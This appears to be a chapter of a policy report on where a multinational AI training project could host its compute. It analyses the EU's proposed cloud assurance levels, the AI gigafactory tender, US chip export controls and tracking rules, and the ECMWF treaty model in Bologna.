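A project that rents computers and can't keep the provider out of them needs to know who the provider is and which governments can give it orders. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission, which drafts the EU's laws, proposed grading cloud companies on both points. Its *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would create four "Union assurance levels" and tell public bodies which level they must buy. The bill also covers faster permits for data centres and support for AI developers, but the levels matter most to a project deciding whether to rent.

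The Commission worries mainly about dependence on foreign providers. Three companies from outside the EU control over 70% of the European cloud market, while the share of EU providers fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there. The Commission fears that foreign laws could force the three companies to hand over data, and that a decision taken abroad could interrupt their service. It also mentions manipulation and sabotage, so its concerns cover all three dangers in the Blueprint's footnote.

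### What each level requires

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) list the criteria. At every level, the provider must be established in the EU and keep its machines there, although a public customer at level 1 can ask for another location.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign owner | Allowed | Allowed, with safeguards | Only from a recognised country | Not allowed |
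| Provider's staff | No general rule | In the EU | EU citizens in the EU | EU citizens in the EU |
| Foreign software | No general rule | Allowed, with audits and an exit plan | Allowed, with audits and an exit plan | Only if no foreign entity controls its development |
| Security certificate | None required | "Substantial" | "Substantial" | "High" |
| Who checks | The provider | Independent auditor | Independent auditor | Independent auditor |

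Level 1 is mostly about location. Almost any foreign company can qualify through a European subsidiary, unless its home country makes companies report software flaws to the government before anyone is known to have exploited them. This condition is presumably aimed at China, which has had such a rule since 2021.

From level 2 upwards, the provider has to list all the software it uses. If some of it is foreign, the provider must block any remote feature that could seriously disrupt the service, have the source code of the security-relevant parts audited, and have a plan for replacing the software if the supplier fails or a foreign government restricts it. Technical support has to come from inside the EU.

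The test at level 3 is control, which is broader than majority ownership. Auditors would examine every shareholder with at least 5% of the capital or votes, anyone who can appoint directors or veto decisions, and any loans or long supply contracts that give someone similar power. A company with only European shareholders could therefore fail if it depended heavily enough on an American lender or supplier.

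Level 4 adds control of the software. No foreign entity may have a decisive say in how a component develops, which flaws its makers fix first, or whether they keep maintaining it. The levels do not restrict where the hardware comes from, so a level 4 provider could use American chips as long as the chips were located in the EU.

The provider would choose and pay the auditor, which is a weakness, though the bill forbids fees that depend on the result. A national authority would then have 60 days to assess the evidence, not counting pauses to ask for more. If it is satisfied, the other member states would have another 60 days to object, and the Commission would settle any remaining dispute. The auditors would review the service every year.

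### Who would have to use them

Within a year of the law taking effect, each member state would have to decide which of its public activities help preserve public order and assign each one level 2, 3 or 4. The candidates include defence, justice and policing, as well as essential sectors such as energy and health. All other public bodies would have to use at least level 1. Private companies in the essential sectors could make the same assessment voluntarily, and the Commission could require it in special cases.

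The Commission estimates that about 1% of existing public-sector workloads need level 4, the strictest grade, while 9% need level 3, 20% need level 2 and 70% need level 1. American-owned subsidiaries could therefore compete for up to 90% of the work, provided they passed the level 2 audit. These figures cover what governments already run in the cloud, such as tax records and email, so they are a poor guide to what a new training project would need.

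A public body could still buy an unrecognised service if no recognised provider could supply what it needed, if it had received no suitable bids in the past year, or if the cost would be disproportionate. The first exception could easily apply to a large training run, because few European providers have thousands of connected AI chips to rent. If so, the law would not prevent a public AI project from renting an ordinary American cluster.

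The obligation would also be limited to cloud services, which the bill defines separately from data centre services. A project that put its own chips in someone else's data centre could apparently choose any landlord, even an American one that might have to let an intelligence agency into the building.

The bill is still at an early stage. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have an equal say in the decision (European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*). On 11 November, Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that members of the Parliament wanted the law to give Europe more control over essential technologies. A week later, the Parliament's research service still classed the bill as legislation in progress (European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act*, 2026).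 The target for final adoption is late 2027 (Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers*, 2026). If the law took effect then, governments would finish their first assessments around the end of 2028 and have up to a year to move to other providers.

### How a foreign company could qualify

At level 2, a foreign-owned provider must show that neither its owner nor its owner's government can obtain customers' data, interrupt or degrade the service, or make the provider apply foreign sanctions that European law does not accept. If the International Criminal Court's prosecutor had used a level 2 email service, the provider would have had to keep his account open despite the American sanctions.

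It is unclear how strictly auditors would apply Level 2. The annex on evidence requires proof that the provider is "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" with a foreign request. Taken literally, that seems almost impossible for a subsidiary whose parent can replace its managers. A Microsoft representative told the French Senate that he could not guarantee that French data would be kept from American authorities. But if auditors accept written policies and separate computer systems as proof, many American subsidiaries will probably pass.

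Level 3 is closed to foreign-controlled providers unless the Commission recognises their home country. The country must already have an EU decision that it protects personal data adequately. It must keep its market open to European cloud companies and have no legal means of making a provider disrupt its service, enforce sanctions that European law does not accept, or withhold advanced technology. The provider still has to pass the same tests of separation as at level 2. (The study that the Commission published alongside the bill, the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), describes levels 3 and 4 as open only to providers that EU entities own and control. The bill itself is more lenient about level 3.)

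The United States could hardly meet these conditions. The sanctions on the Court are the kind of measure the bill rules out, and the order against Fable 5 showed that the US government can withhold an advanced technology from the whole world overnight.

Friendly countries might have trouble too. The Commission discussed its plans with Britain, Japan and Switzerland, all of which have sanctions laws that bind their companies. The Commission would presumably overlook sanctions that match the EU's, but these countries could impose others later. The EU's data protection decision on Canada covers only commercial organisations, and the RCMP's refusal to use the treaty process against OVHcloud would not help Canada's case. India has no such decision. In a shared project with members outside the EU, companies from some of those members might therefore count as foreign.

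### A European subsidiary of an American company

Amazon opened its AWS European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026. German subsidiaries run it separately from Amazon's other regions, and the staff who operate it live in the EU. Amazon says the service could keep running indefinitely without a connection to the rest of the world.

It should meet level 1 easily. Whether it meets level 2 would depend on the audit, and it cannot meet level 3 because an American company owns it. The Commission writes in the bill that the special versions cloud companies have launched "do not address the core sovereignty issues". It is a little odd, then, that these same companies could qualify for level 2.

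The service protects availability best, at least against a broken connection or an end to updates. If Amazon had to stop supplying updates, its European employees could fix flaws themselves using a copy of the source code. But they would have to maintain an enormous body of software without most of the people who wrote it. They could probably repair urgent flaws for a long time but would fall behind in supporting new chips and features.

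If the United States ordered companies to shut out a customer, the German company might be legally free to go on serving it, because American sanctions usually bind American companies but not subsidiaries incorporated abroad. But its parent could not help, and under German law the owner of an ordinary private company can give its managers instructions. The managers could refuse an unlawful instruction, but the owner could then try to replace them, so it would be risky for a project to rely on their refusal.

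The arrangement protects confidentiality only partly. Keeping data and administrators in Germany makes casual access from Seattle harder, but a court might well decide that Amazon controls its subsidiary's data, and the CLOUD Act would then apply. The arrangement does least for integrity, because Amazon writes the software and the people who check and install it in Germany also work for Amazon.

### American software under French control

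S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence company Thales, sells cloud services built on Google's technology. It runs them in France with its own staff, who test Google's updates before installing them. In December 2025 the French agency ANSSI gave S3NS's main service the SecNumCloud label, whose conditions include protection from non-European law. Bleu, owned by the French companies Orange and Capgemini, does much the same with Microsoft's software.

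Either these offers seem to have been designed for level 3, or level 3 was designed with them in mind. A note in the annex confirms that joint ventures between European and foreign companies can qualify. Some doubt remains about control, because auditors have to consider very important long-term supply agreements that come with structural links between the companies. S3NS could not exist without Google's software, and it cannot reach level 4 because Google decides how that software develops.

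S3NS protects confidentiality much better than Amazon's subsidiary does. An American court can order Google to hand over a customer's files, but Google doesn't have them and can't make Thales release them. A customer still has to trust that Google's code contains no backdoor. Testing the updates gives some protection against tampering, though no one can fully inspect so much code. As for availability, Google cannot simply tell S3NS to cut off a customer.

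If the US government forbade Google to supply updates, S3NS's machines would keep running on the last version they received. The danger would grow slowly, as attackers found flaws that S3NS might be unable to repair. A ministry that expects to use its cloud for twenty years would have to start leaving almost at once, using the exit plan that level 3 requires. A training run is less exposed because it ends sooner. If the updates had stopped on day 10 of the 73-day South Korean run, the project would have had to continue without them for only nine more weeks. Customers already wait longer than that for some fixes, such as AMD's complete fix for Mior.

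So the French arrangement protects a project better against spying or a sudden cut-off, while Amazon's may protect it better against a long break in the supply of software. A government that wanted to stop the project would probably choose a sudden cut-off.

### Training a model at the higher levels

The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research centre, objects that advanced AI cannot be fully insulated from foreign influence. The bill's criteria support this objection. They exempt hardware, but Nvidia's chips need Nvidia's drivers and CUDA programming tools, which are software whose development an American company controls. A strict reading of level 4 therefore excludes any cloud that uses the chips on which most advanced models are trained. AMD publishes more of its code, which a European company could in principle take over, but AMD still leads its development.

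Lawmakers could treat drivers as part of the hardware, which would make level 4 achievable but less meaningful. Or they could keep the rule and accept that nobody will train a large model at level 4 for years.

The Commission would presumably reply that it never promised full insulation. The bill has four levels because it treats independence as a matter of degree, and it states that most public services do not need the highest ones. The objection rules out complete independence, but partial independence is still useful. Level 3 would keep an American company's administrators away from the weights even if the chips and their drivers were American, which would remove some of the most practical ways to steal the weights or stop a run.

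The rules on data create a more awkward problem for a multinational project. From level 2 upwards, data generated by using the service may not be used to train an AI system operated by a foreign country or company, and may not leave the EU "in any case". The clause is probably meant to stop cloud companies from training their own models on customers' logs. But the annex also counts whatever a customer produces on the service as customer data, and in a training run that includes the weights. On a literal reading, Canada could help pay for a model trained on a level 2 cloud in France and then be unable to take its copy home.

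A separate rule lets public customers approve transfers abroad at levels 2 and 3, so the two provisions seem to conflict. At level 4, data classed as sensitive in a risk assessment must stay in the EU without exception. That would rule out sending even encrypted checkpoints to Canada. The EU is large enough for a backup far from the main site, so this is less dangerous than the residency rules were in Bahrain. But a project with members outside the EU would need lawmakers to reword these clauses, or would have to copy the useful criteria into its own contract without these clauses.

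### Complaints that the levels are too strict or too loose

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon and Google, calls the bill discriminatory and warns of market fragmentation (Peters, 2026, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*). The levels are designed to treat companies differently according to who controls them. The Commission argues that trade rules allow such restrictions when public order requires them. Its case is stronger for defence and policing than for the long list of other sectors governments could include.

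CISPE, a trade body for European cloud companies, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the levels would increase dependence on American technology. The complaint has some merit. Amazon's subsidiary could qualify for level 1 and perhaps level 2, and S3NS, which uses Google's software, could qualify for level 3. A cautious official could then buy a familiar American product with the EU's approval. A European company with its own software would get no extra credit for it below level 4, which would leave a reserved market of about 1%.

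In reply, the Commission argues that the levels should help European providers, because they can prove their independence more easily and cheaply. It also wants public buyers to give some credit for European technology when they buy innovative cloud and AI services. The suggested maximum is 15 points out of 120, which would decide only close contests. Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), a report produced with a law professor from the University of Amsterdam, also concludes that the bill is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build European open-source alternatives. It objects that the bill treats dependence as a problem of information security.

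CISPE and Open Future seem right about the market as a whole. Their argument matters less to a single project choosing a supplier, because S3NS offers real protection against American orders whether or not its success enriches Google. But if Europe bought only licensed American software for ten or twenty years, it would have fewer people able to replace that software.

### Whether large clouds are better defended

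The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says that trust in a cloud should depend more on its security practices than on its location. A small national provider may be free of foreign orders but still lose all its data to a competent hacker, whereas Amazon, Google and Microsoft can afford far larger security teams. There is evidence both for and against this view.

In May 2020 intruders broke into publicly owned supercomputers in several European countries, including Britain, Germany and Switzerland. The University of Edinburgh took ARCHER, then Britain's national academic supercomputer, offline for more than a week and made users replace their passwords and login keys. The intruders had stolen login details from researchers at other institutions and used them to move from one centre to the next. At some sites they mined cryptocurrency, but someone with the same access might have copied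 research data, which would have been worse.

Most of these machines would have done well on location and ownership, since they were in Europe and run by public institutions, but that did not protect them because the weakness was in how scientists logged in. The incident doesn't prove that a hyperscaler would have done better, as a stolen key can open a rented machine too. But a second login factor, which large clouds offer as standard, would probably have stopped much of it. A multinational AI project would be exposed in the same way, because hundreds of researchers at many institutes would connect to one cluster.

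Three years later, hackers linked to China broke into email accounts on Microsoft's cloud. They had obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens, the small files that prove a user has logged in, and used it to forge tokens for other people's accounts. They reached the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The State Department discovered the theft itself, using detailed logs that it paid extra for. A US government review board concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

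Neither great resources nor domestic ownership prevented this theft. The supplier was one of the richest technology companies in the world, and the main victim was its home country's government. The case also shows that in a large cloud, one stolen key can open many customers' accounts at once. In 2020 the intruders had to break into the centres one at a time, although shared logins made this easier than it should have been.

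The two incidents show that ownership makes little difference to a thief, but they are too few to show which kind of provider loses data more often. Large clouds probably defend themselves better on average, but they are also more attractive targets. The Atlantic Council's argument therefore holds for hackers, but not for lawful orders, which even a highly skilled security team at Microsoft would have to carry out.

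From level 2 upwards, the bill would require providers to have a security certificate as well as protection from foreign control. The EU has been working on a certificate for cloud services since 2019 but has not adopted one, so providers would use national certificates or show that they met the highest applicable standards. At level 1, providers would vouch for their own security. The criticism applies most clearly to this level, which covers about 70% of public workloads, because the law would require a European location but rely largely on the provider's word for security.

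## Europe's AI gigafactories: European sites, American chips

A shared project that follows the Blueprint's advice will mostly have to build computing capacity rather than rent it. The EU plans to build AI gigafactories, data centres on European soil that each have the computing power of at least 75,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The Blueprint's signatories counted on these sites to meet the needs of bridge powers for the next few years. Private consortia, each led by a European organisation, would own the sites, but the chips would almost certainly be American.

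### JUPITER, a computer that public bodies own

The EU buys its supercomputers through EuroHPC, the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, which pools money from the EU and its participating states. The most powerful of them, JUPITER, is at the Jülich research centre in western Germany. It cost about €500 million, including several years of operation. EuroHPC paid half, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia shared the rest. EuroHPC owns the machine and Jülich's staff run it.

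Computing time is divided according to funding. About half the hours go to researchers and companies across the participating states, who apply through open calls, and Germany allocates the other half. A shared AI project could work the same way, with each member receiving hours in proportion to what it paid. No private operator would control the members' access to the machine.

JUPITER contains about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. The South Korean run started on 1,024 chips of similar speed, about 4% of JUPITER, so a run of that size would fit easily. A much larger one would displace hundreds of research projects for months. In November 2026 JUPITER was still among the world's ten most powerful systems, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). Europe's next machine of this class, Alice Recoque in France,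 should arrive in 2027 with AI chips from AMD. Public ownership lets Europe decide who uses its supercomputers, but Europe still depends on American companies for the chips.

### What the gigafactory tender offers

A consortium of companies, investors and perhaps public bodies would finance, build and own each gigafactory. EuroHPC and 18 participating states want to buy computing time from it and would be among its customers. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) describe two sizes of gigafactory.

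| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size at opening, in H100 equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum full size, in H100 equivalents | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Minimum power for the computers at full size | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |
| EU money on offer now, per site | €100 million | €200 million |
| Possible EU money later, per site | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

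A medium site would therefore be about the size of JUPITER when it opens. Each newer chip does the work of two or more H100s, so the actual number of chips would be smaller.

Participating states must at least match the EU's money. If every site received the maximum, the EU would pay €5 billion and the total would reach the €10 billion in the headlines. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) points out that the EU has committed only about €1 billion of its €5 billion. The other €4 billion depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reports that the EU hopes the scheme will attract another €20 billion of private money.

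The EU's contribution also may not exceed 17% of what a site spends on computing equipment, which includes chips, networks, storage and their cooling but not the building or the electricity. A medium site would have to spend at least €588 million on equipment to receive its full €100 million. EuroHPC puts the total cost of a site at €4–5 billion or more, so private investors would pay most of it.

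EuroHPC originally planned to let bidders choose between an upfront grant and a promise to buy computing time later, but the tender offers only the promise. Payments begin when the site opens and continue for five years, so a consortium has to raise all the money for the site before it opens. Taxpayers lose little if a site never opens, but they own nothing when the contract ends. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes the public money as guaranteed demand.

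Suppose the EU and the host state each pay for 17% of the equipment at a new large site. Together they might get a fifth of the computing hours, or 8,000 H100 equivalents, rather than a third, because the price also has to cover the building, electricity, staff and profit. The first contract reserves about 40% of the public share for ready-made services, such as access to finished models, which would leave about 4,800 H100 equivalents for developing new models. That is three times what the South Korean consortium had at its peak, though the EU and the host state would have to agree to use it together.

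They would also have to persuade the operator to make all the chips available at the same time. For very heavy work, such as training a large model, the consortium must provide an undivided block of chips only "on a best-efforts basis and to the extent possible". Other customers will also have contracts, so a project that needed 5,000 chips for ten weeks would benefit from getting a firm date in writing.

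### Two deadlines and an opening in 2028

The programme is already late. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced it in February 2025, and 76 groups had expressed interest by June. The EU passed the necessary regulation in January 2026. EuroHPC JU at one point told governments and bidders to expect the call in February or later, but published it on 30 July, with bids due on 12 November.

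In October EuroHPC moved the deadline for bids to 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that none had arrived, but the original deadline was still three weeks away, and a consortium preparing a bid worth billions has little reason to submit it early.

On 5 November EuroHPC extended the deadline again, but only for medium sites. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gives 3 December 2026 as the deadline for large sites and 4 February 2027 for medium ones. Some governments needed more time to pass their budgets and commit their share of the funding. A bid is eligible only if the host state's government has formally promised money, so a consortium that already has land, power and investors can still have to wait for a parliament to vote.

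EuroHPC expected to choose the winners in early 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Each consortium must then open its site within 18 months of signing the contract. If the consortium for the first large site signs in spring 2027, it must open the site by autumn 2028. A consortium that already has a suitable building could open sooner, though much depends on how fast its country can connect it to the grid.

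A full-size gigafactory seems unlikely before 2029, because the money for expansion is not available before 2028 and the consortium then has up to a year to install the chips. The Blueprint projected that the hardware for the world's leading cluster would cost $20.6 billion by 2028, about four times the estimated cost of an entire gigafactory. The sites would be useful for many purposes, but none would be at the frontier by itself.

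### Which companies count as European

Article 12b(3) of the amended EuroHPC regulation requires the call to restrict or exclude companies from non-participating states if their involvement in a consortium would harm the EU's strategic interests, autonomy or security. In principle, the restrictions do not apply to companies from countries that have signed a gigafactory cooperation agreement or similar deal with the EU.

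EuroHPC has applied this generously. The tender is open to companies from any member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies that includes the United States, Canada and South Korea. It is also open to companies from countries with certain technology partnerships with the EU, which presumably covers India. An American company can therefore invest in a gigafactory and help build it.

The strict test applies to the coordinator, the member that leads the consortium. It must be established in the EU and controlled by EU states, companies or citizens. The test of control is much like the one at level 3 of the Commission's cloud bill. Veto rights, loans and supply contracts count as well as shares, and influence counts even if nobody uses it. The assessors trace ownership through every layer until they reach people or governments. The power to approve the budget or appoint senior managers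 can count as control on its own.

In an example similar to one in EuroHPC's guidance, a French company that wants to be coordinator is owned 40% by a French investor, 40% by a German company and 20% by an American company. On paper, Europeans hold 80%. But if an American owns most of the German company, Americans control 60% of the votes and the French company fails the test. It is hard to see how an assessor would apply the rule on supply contracts to Nvidia, on which nearly every bidder will depend.

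The tender is less strict about the hosting entity, which runs the site. The entity must be established in a member state and keep the machines there, but the tender has no explicit ownership test. The German subsidiary of an American company could apparently qualify, though it would probably lose points because the evaluators also assess how well each site is protected from foreign laws and unauthorised access.

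A wider exception covers "anchor customers", the large buyers that make a site profitable. These may include hyperscalers, which can run their share of the machines themselves and are exempt from many of the independence rules. If a project rented time from Microsoft inside a gigafactory, its computers would be on European soil, in a data centre with a European coordinator, but an American company would still operate them. Buying directly from the consortium would protect the project much better.

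### Who could stop a training run there

If Canada and France trained a model at a gigafactory in Spain, the Spanish state could stop the training run, and the operator could do so more easily. Neither has an obvious reason to, but a treaty or contract would need to cover both possibilities.

The project would also need permission to use the site. Each site must screen its users, including those of anchor customers, and a supervisory board called the Public Governance Body must approve access for organisations from outside the EU if the agreement might raise security concerns. Canadian researchers might therefore have to wait for approval, while their French colleagues would presumably have no difficulty. This gives the public side some influence over who may take part in a multinational project.

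A foreign takeover is another danger. The Public Governance Body must authorise any major change of ownership. If a foreign company nevertheless gained control of the coordinator, EuroHPC might have to terminate the contract. Termination would punish the consortium, but it could also interrupt the training run the rule was meant to protect.

If the US government imposed sanctions on the project, American companies in the consortium would have to stop helping, but a European coordinator with its own staff could probably continue. This is a real advantage over ordinary cloud rental, though it would be much smaller if a subsidiary of an American company ran the site, and it does not extend to the chips.

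### The chips and the licences

Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm have signed letters of intent for the gigafactory programme. Such letters usually state a general purpose without fixing quantities, prices or delivery dates. Having three suppliers helps if Nvidia runs short or raises its prices, although Qualcomm's AI chips are mainly for running finished models. But all three companies are American, so choosing between them gives no protection against an order from the US government.

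American policy on who may buy these chips has changed several times since January 2025. That month, the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that divided the world into three groups. Ten EU members, including Germany, France and Spain, could import advanced chips almost freely. The other 17, including Poland, Portugal and Greece, were in the middle group, where each country was limited to roughly 50,000 H100 equivalents through 2027, except for data centres built by specially approved companies. A single medium gigafactory built to full size would have exceeded that limit. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

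The changes were larger for China. In April 2025 the US began to require a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy earlier export rules. In July it agreed to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200, and the US still allows these sales case by case (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The newer Blackwell chips remain off limits, and Congress is about to turn that policy into a ban of at least 18 months.

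Europe has so far had much easier treatment. In a joint statement with the US in August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt American security requirements that keep the technology from leaking to rivals. The US government wants these sales, which is probably Europe's best protection. But a gigafactory will buy its chips over several years, and the Biden rule shows that an American government can divide EU members into favoured and less favoured customers without asking them.

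### The dispute over the H20

On 31 July 2025, soon after the US agreed to let H20 sales resume, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia and told it to explain the security risks of "backdoors" in the H20 and to provide documents. The regulator claimed that American experts had said the technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence.

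Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors, kill switches or spyware. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that chips should never contain them, because hackers and hostile governments would eventually find any hidden control and use it.

Both sides had something to gain from their claims. China wanted its companies to buy domestic chips, and Nvidia would lose customers worldwide if it admitted that its chips could be controlled remotely. Nobody appears to have published proof that such a control exists, and it would be equally hard to prove that none does, because a modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors and runs internal software that its maker writes. A European buyer has to rely on much the same assurances as a Chinese one, though it has better reasons to expect American goodwill.

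### The Chip Security Act

The regulator had also mentioned proposals in the U.S. Congress to make exported chips traceable. The main one was the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. Smugglers had been getting restricted chips into China. *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls location verification a key proposal for enforcing the export controls.

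The bill would give the US Commerce Department a year from the bill becoming law to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips. The text that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June covers exports to any country, so it would apply to shipments to Germany as well as Malaysia. The mechanism would have to reveal whether someone has diverted the chip to a forbidden destination.

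Commerce could choose between several methods, including inspections, statements from the company, and "pings", in which the chip answers a signal (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Rehman notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that one method is enough, and objects that the bill asks for "periodic" inspections when only surprise visits would catch a smuggler. That objection seems right, though Commerce could still make the visits unannounced.

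A ping works because signals cannot travel faster than light. In optical fibre they cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Frankfurt sends a question and gets the chip's signed answer five milliseconds later, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 500 kilometres. A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by delaying its answer, but cannot make a chip in Beijing appear to be in Jülich. The method fails if someone copies the chip's secret key and answers from another machine.

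The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements potentially infeasible in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia staff privately told him they could do it. Nvidia has since introduced some location checks voluntarily. On 30 November it began requiring newer cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which uses server data and signal delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

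This could conflict with the gigafactory tender, which requires a site to store and process all its operational data in the EU, explicitly including telemetry, the automatic readings that machines send about themselves. A newly founded gigafactory operator might well be among the companies that must run Nvidia's software. If that software sends its readings to the United States, the operator could not satisfy both Nvidia and EuroHPC. The likely solution is a server in Europe that passes on only a yes or no about location, but someone would have to negotiate it.

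The bill is close to becoming law. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House of Representatives had included the measure in the final version of the annual defence bill, along with the ban on Blackwell sales to China, and that Congress was on track to pass the package within days. Commerce would then have until about the end of 2027 to impose the requirement. Since the first gigafactories will probably install their chips in 2028, many of those chips would have to carry or come with such a mechanism.

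Supporters of location checks on chips see an advantage for allies. The first draft of the *Chip Security Act* (2025), from Rep. Huizenga's office, suggested that better protection against smuggling might let the US relax its controls and send larger shipments to friendly countries. That is plausible, because a government that can check where chips are has less reason to ration them. A location check also cannot stop a chip from computing. But it might make a permanent connection between the chip and an American company or agency seem normal, and a later law could require more.

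### Refused deliveries, lost support and remote shutdown

If the US turned against a European AI project, the simplest measure would be to block sales of new chips. It has already done this to China, and the Commerce Department can do it with a letter to Nvidia. The order could arrive overnight, but the harm would come slowly, because a training run that already had its chips would continue. The site would be unable to grow, however, and a medium gigafactory opens with only a third of its final capacity and a large one with 40%. According to the Blueprint's figures, spending on the leading cluster's hardware grows by a factor of 1.9 each year, so a site that could buy nothing for two years would fall behind by a factor of about 3.6.

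The US could also bar suppliers from providing software updates, repairs and advice. This does not seem to have happened to any AI data centre in an allied country, but the chip industry has close precedents. In October 2022 American toolmakers withdrew their engineers from YMTC, a Chinese maker of memory chips, within days of new US rules. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department sent letters to the main suppliers of chip-design software, which then cut off Chinese customers. One of these suppliers was Siemens, a German company whose design software comes largely from an American subsidiary. The US lifted the restriction after about five weeks.

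Losing support would do harm sooner than losing access to new chips, though perhaps less than people expect. Nvidia's drivers and programming tools would keep working without updates, like Google's software at S3NS. Hardware failures are a better guide to how long a site would last. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, faulty chips or their memory interrupted the run 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, if each fault destroyed a chip, a site with 25,000 chips would lose about 450 of them during a 73-day run, or under 2%. In a year it would lose about 2,300, or 9%. A project could therefore protect a single run by keeping a few hundred spares and local copies of all the software. Losing support would be a more serious problem for a site meant to operate for five years.

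Disabling the chips that are already installed would be by far the fastest method. A run would stop within minutes, and the project would keep its checkpoints but be unable to use its machines. The evidence that anyone can do this to an AI chip is also the weakest, consisting mainly of China's unproven claim about the H20. However, Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that the Dutch company ASML could remotely disable its most advanced chipmaking machines in Taiwan, which cost over $200 million each, if China invaded. An American supplier could presumably build a similar control into a chip.

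The right defence would depend on how the control worked. If a command from outside triggered it, the operator could keep the cluster off the internet and let researchers in through a few closely watched connections. But if the chip needed a new permit from its maker every few months, cutting the connection would stop it from working. A cautious buyer could disconnect one rack and run it for half a year before ordering the rest. This would reveal a permit requirement if the permit expired within that time, but not a hidden control triggered by a command that nobody had sent.

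## A shared supercomputer under treaty: the European weather centre's move to Bologna

The Blueprint assumes that a member state is a safe host for a shared project's chips. European states have relied on a similar assumption for about fifty years at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs a supercomputer to predict the weather up to about two weeks ahead. Its 23 members share the machine under a treaty that bars the host state from entering the building without permission. The centre is not an EU body, and its members include Switzerland, Norway and Türkiye. In 2022 it moved its data centre from Reading in Britain to Bologna in Italy without interrupting its forecasts.

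### What the members own, pay and receive

ECMWF's *Amended Convention Establishing the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts* (2005) makes the centre a legal person in every member state, so it can sign contracts and own property. In Bologna, the region of Emilia-Romagna owns the building and the centre runs the data centre inside it. The centre gets its supercomputers through service contracts with manufacturers. *ECMWF Site Update* (Treiber, 2024) lists IBM as the manufacturer until 2014, then Cray, and now the French company Atos, with contracts that usually aim for four years of operation. Under such a contract the manufacturer may still own the machine, which would affect how well the treaty protects it.

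Each state pays in proportion to its gross national income. In the original treaty's provisional scale, West Germany paid 21.12% and Luxembourg 0.12%. Every state has one vote, but a budget passes only if two-thirds of the states support it and those states pay two-thirds of the contributions. On the original scale, West Germany and France together could have blocked a budget, and so could a group of small states that paid very little.

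The Convention entitles members to a "sufficient proportion" of the computing capacity for their own research and lets the Council, on which all members sit, set the figure. Treiber puts the members' share at 25%, and the centre uses the rest. The members' share serves about 500 outside users and some 15 forecasting systems that need results at fixed times.

The centre also owns everything it produces. Each member gets a free licence to use the centre's programs and technology for weather forecasting, and the Council decides the terms for other uses. The joint body running an AI project could likewise own the model's weights and give each member a copy to run at home. The licence should probably be broader, because members would use a general-purpose model in more ways than a treaty could list.

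### What the host state may not do

Under ECMWF's *Amended Protocol on the Privileges and Immunities* (2004), the centre's premises and archives are "inviolable". The host's authorities may enter only if the director-general agrees, though they may assume consent in a fire. With a few exceptions, such as traffic accidents, members' courts have no jurisdiction over the centre's official work, and no member may requisition, confiscate or expropriate its property. If an Italian court sent the centre a production order like the one OVHcloud received in Ontario, the centre could refuse it. ECMWF's *Convention and Protocol* explains that the centre has these protections because no member's laws should take precedence over the others'.

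ECMWF's *Agreement* with the German government, signed in December 2022, covers the centre's office in Bonn and is more detailed than the older Protocol. It counts equipment as part of the premises if the centre possesses and uses it, whoever owns it. An AI project with leased chips would need this wording, because the Protocol protects "the Centre's property", and a court might decide that a leased machine belongs to the manufacturer.

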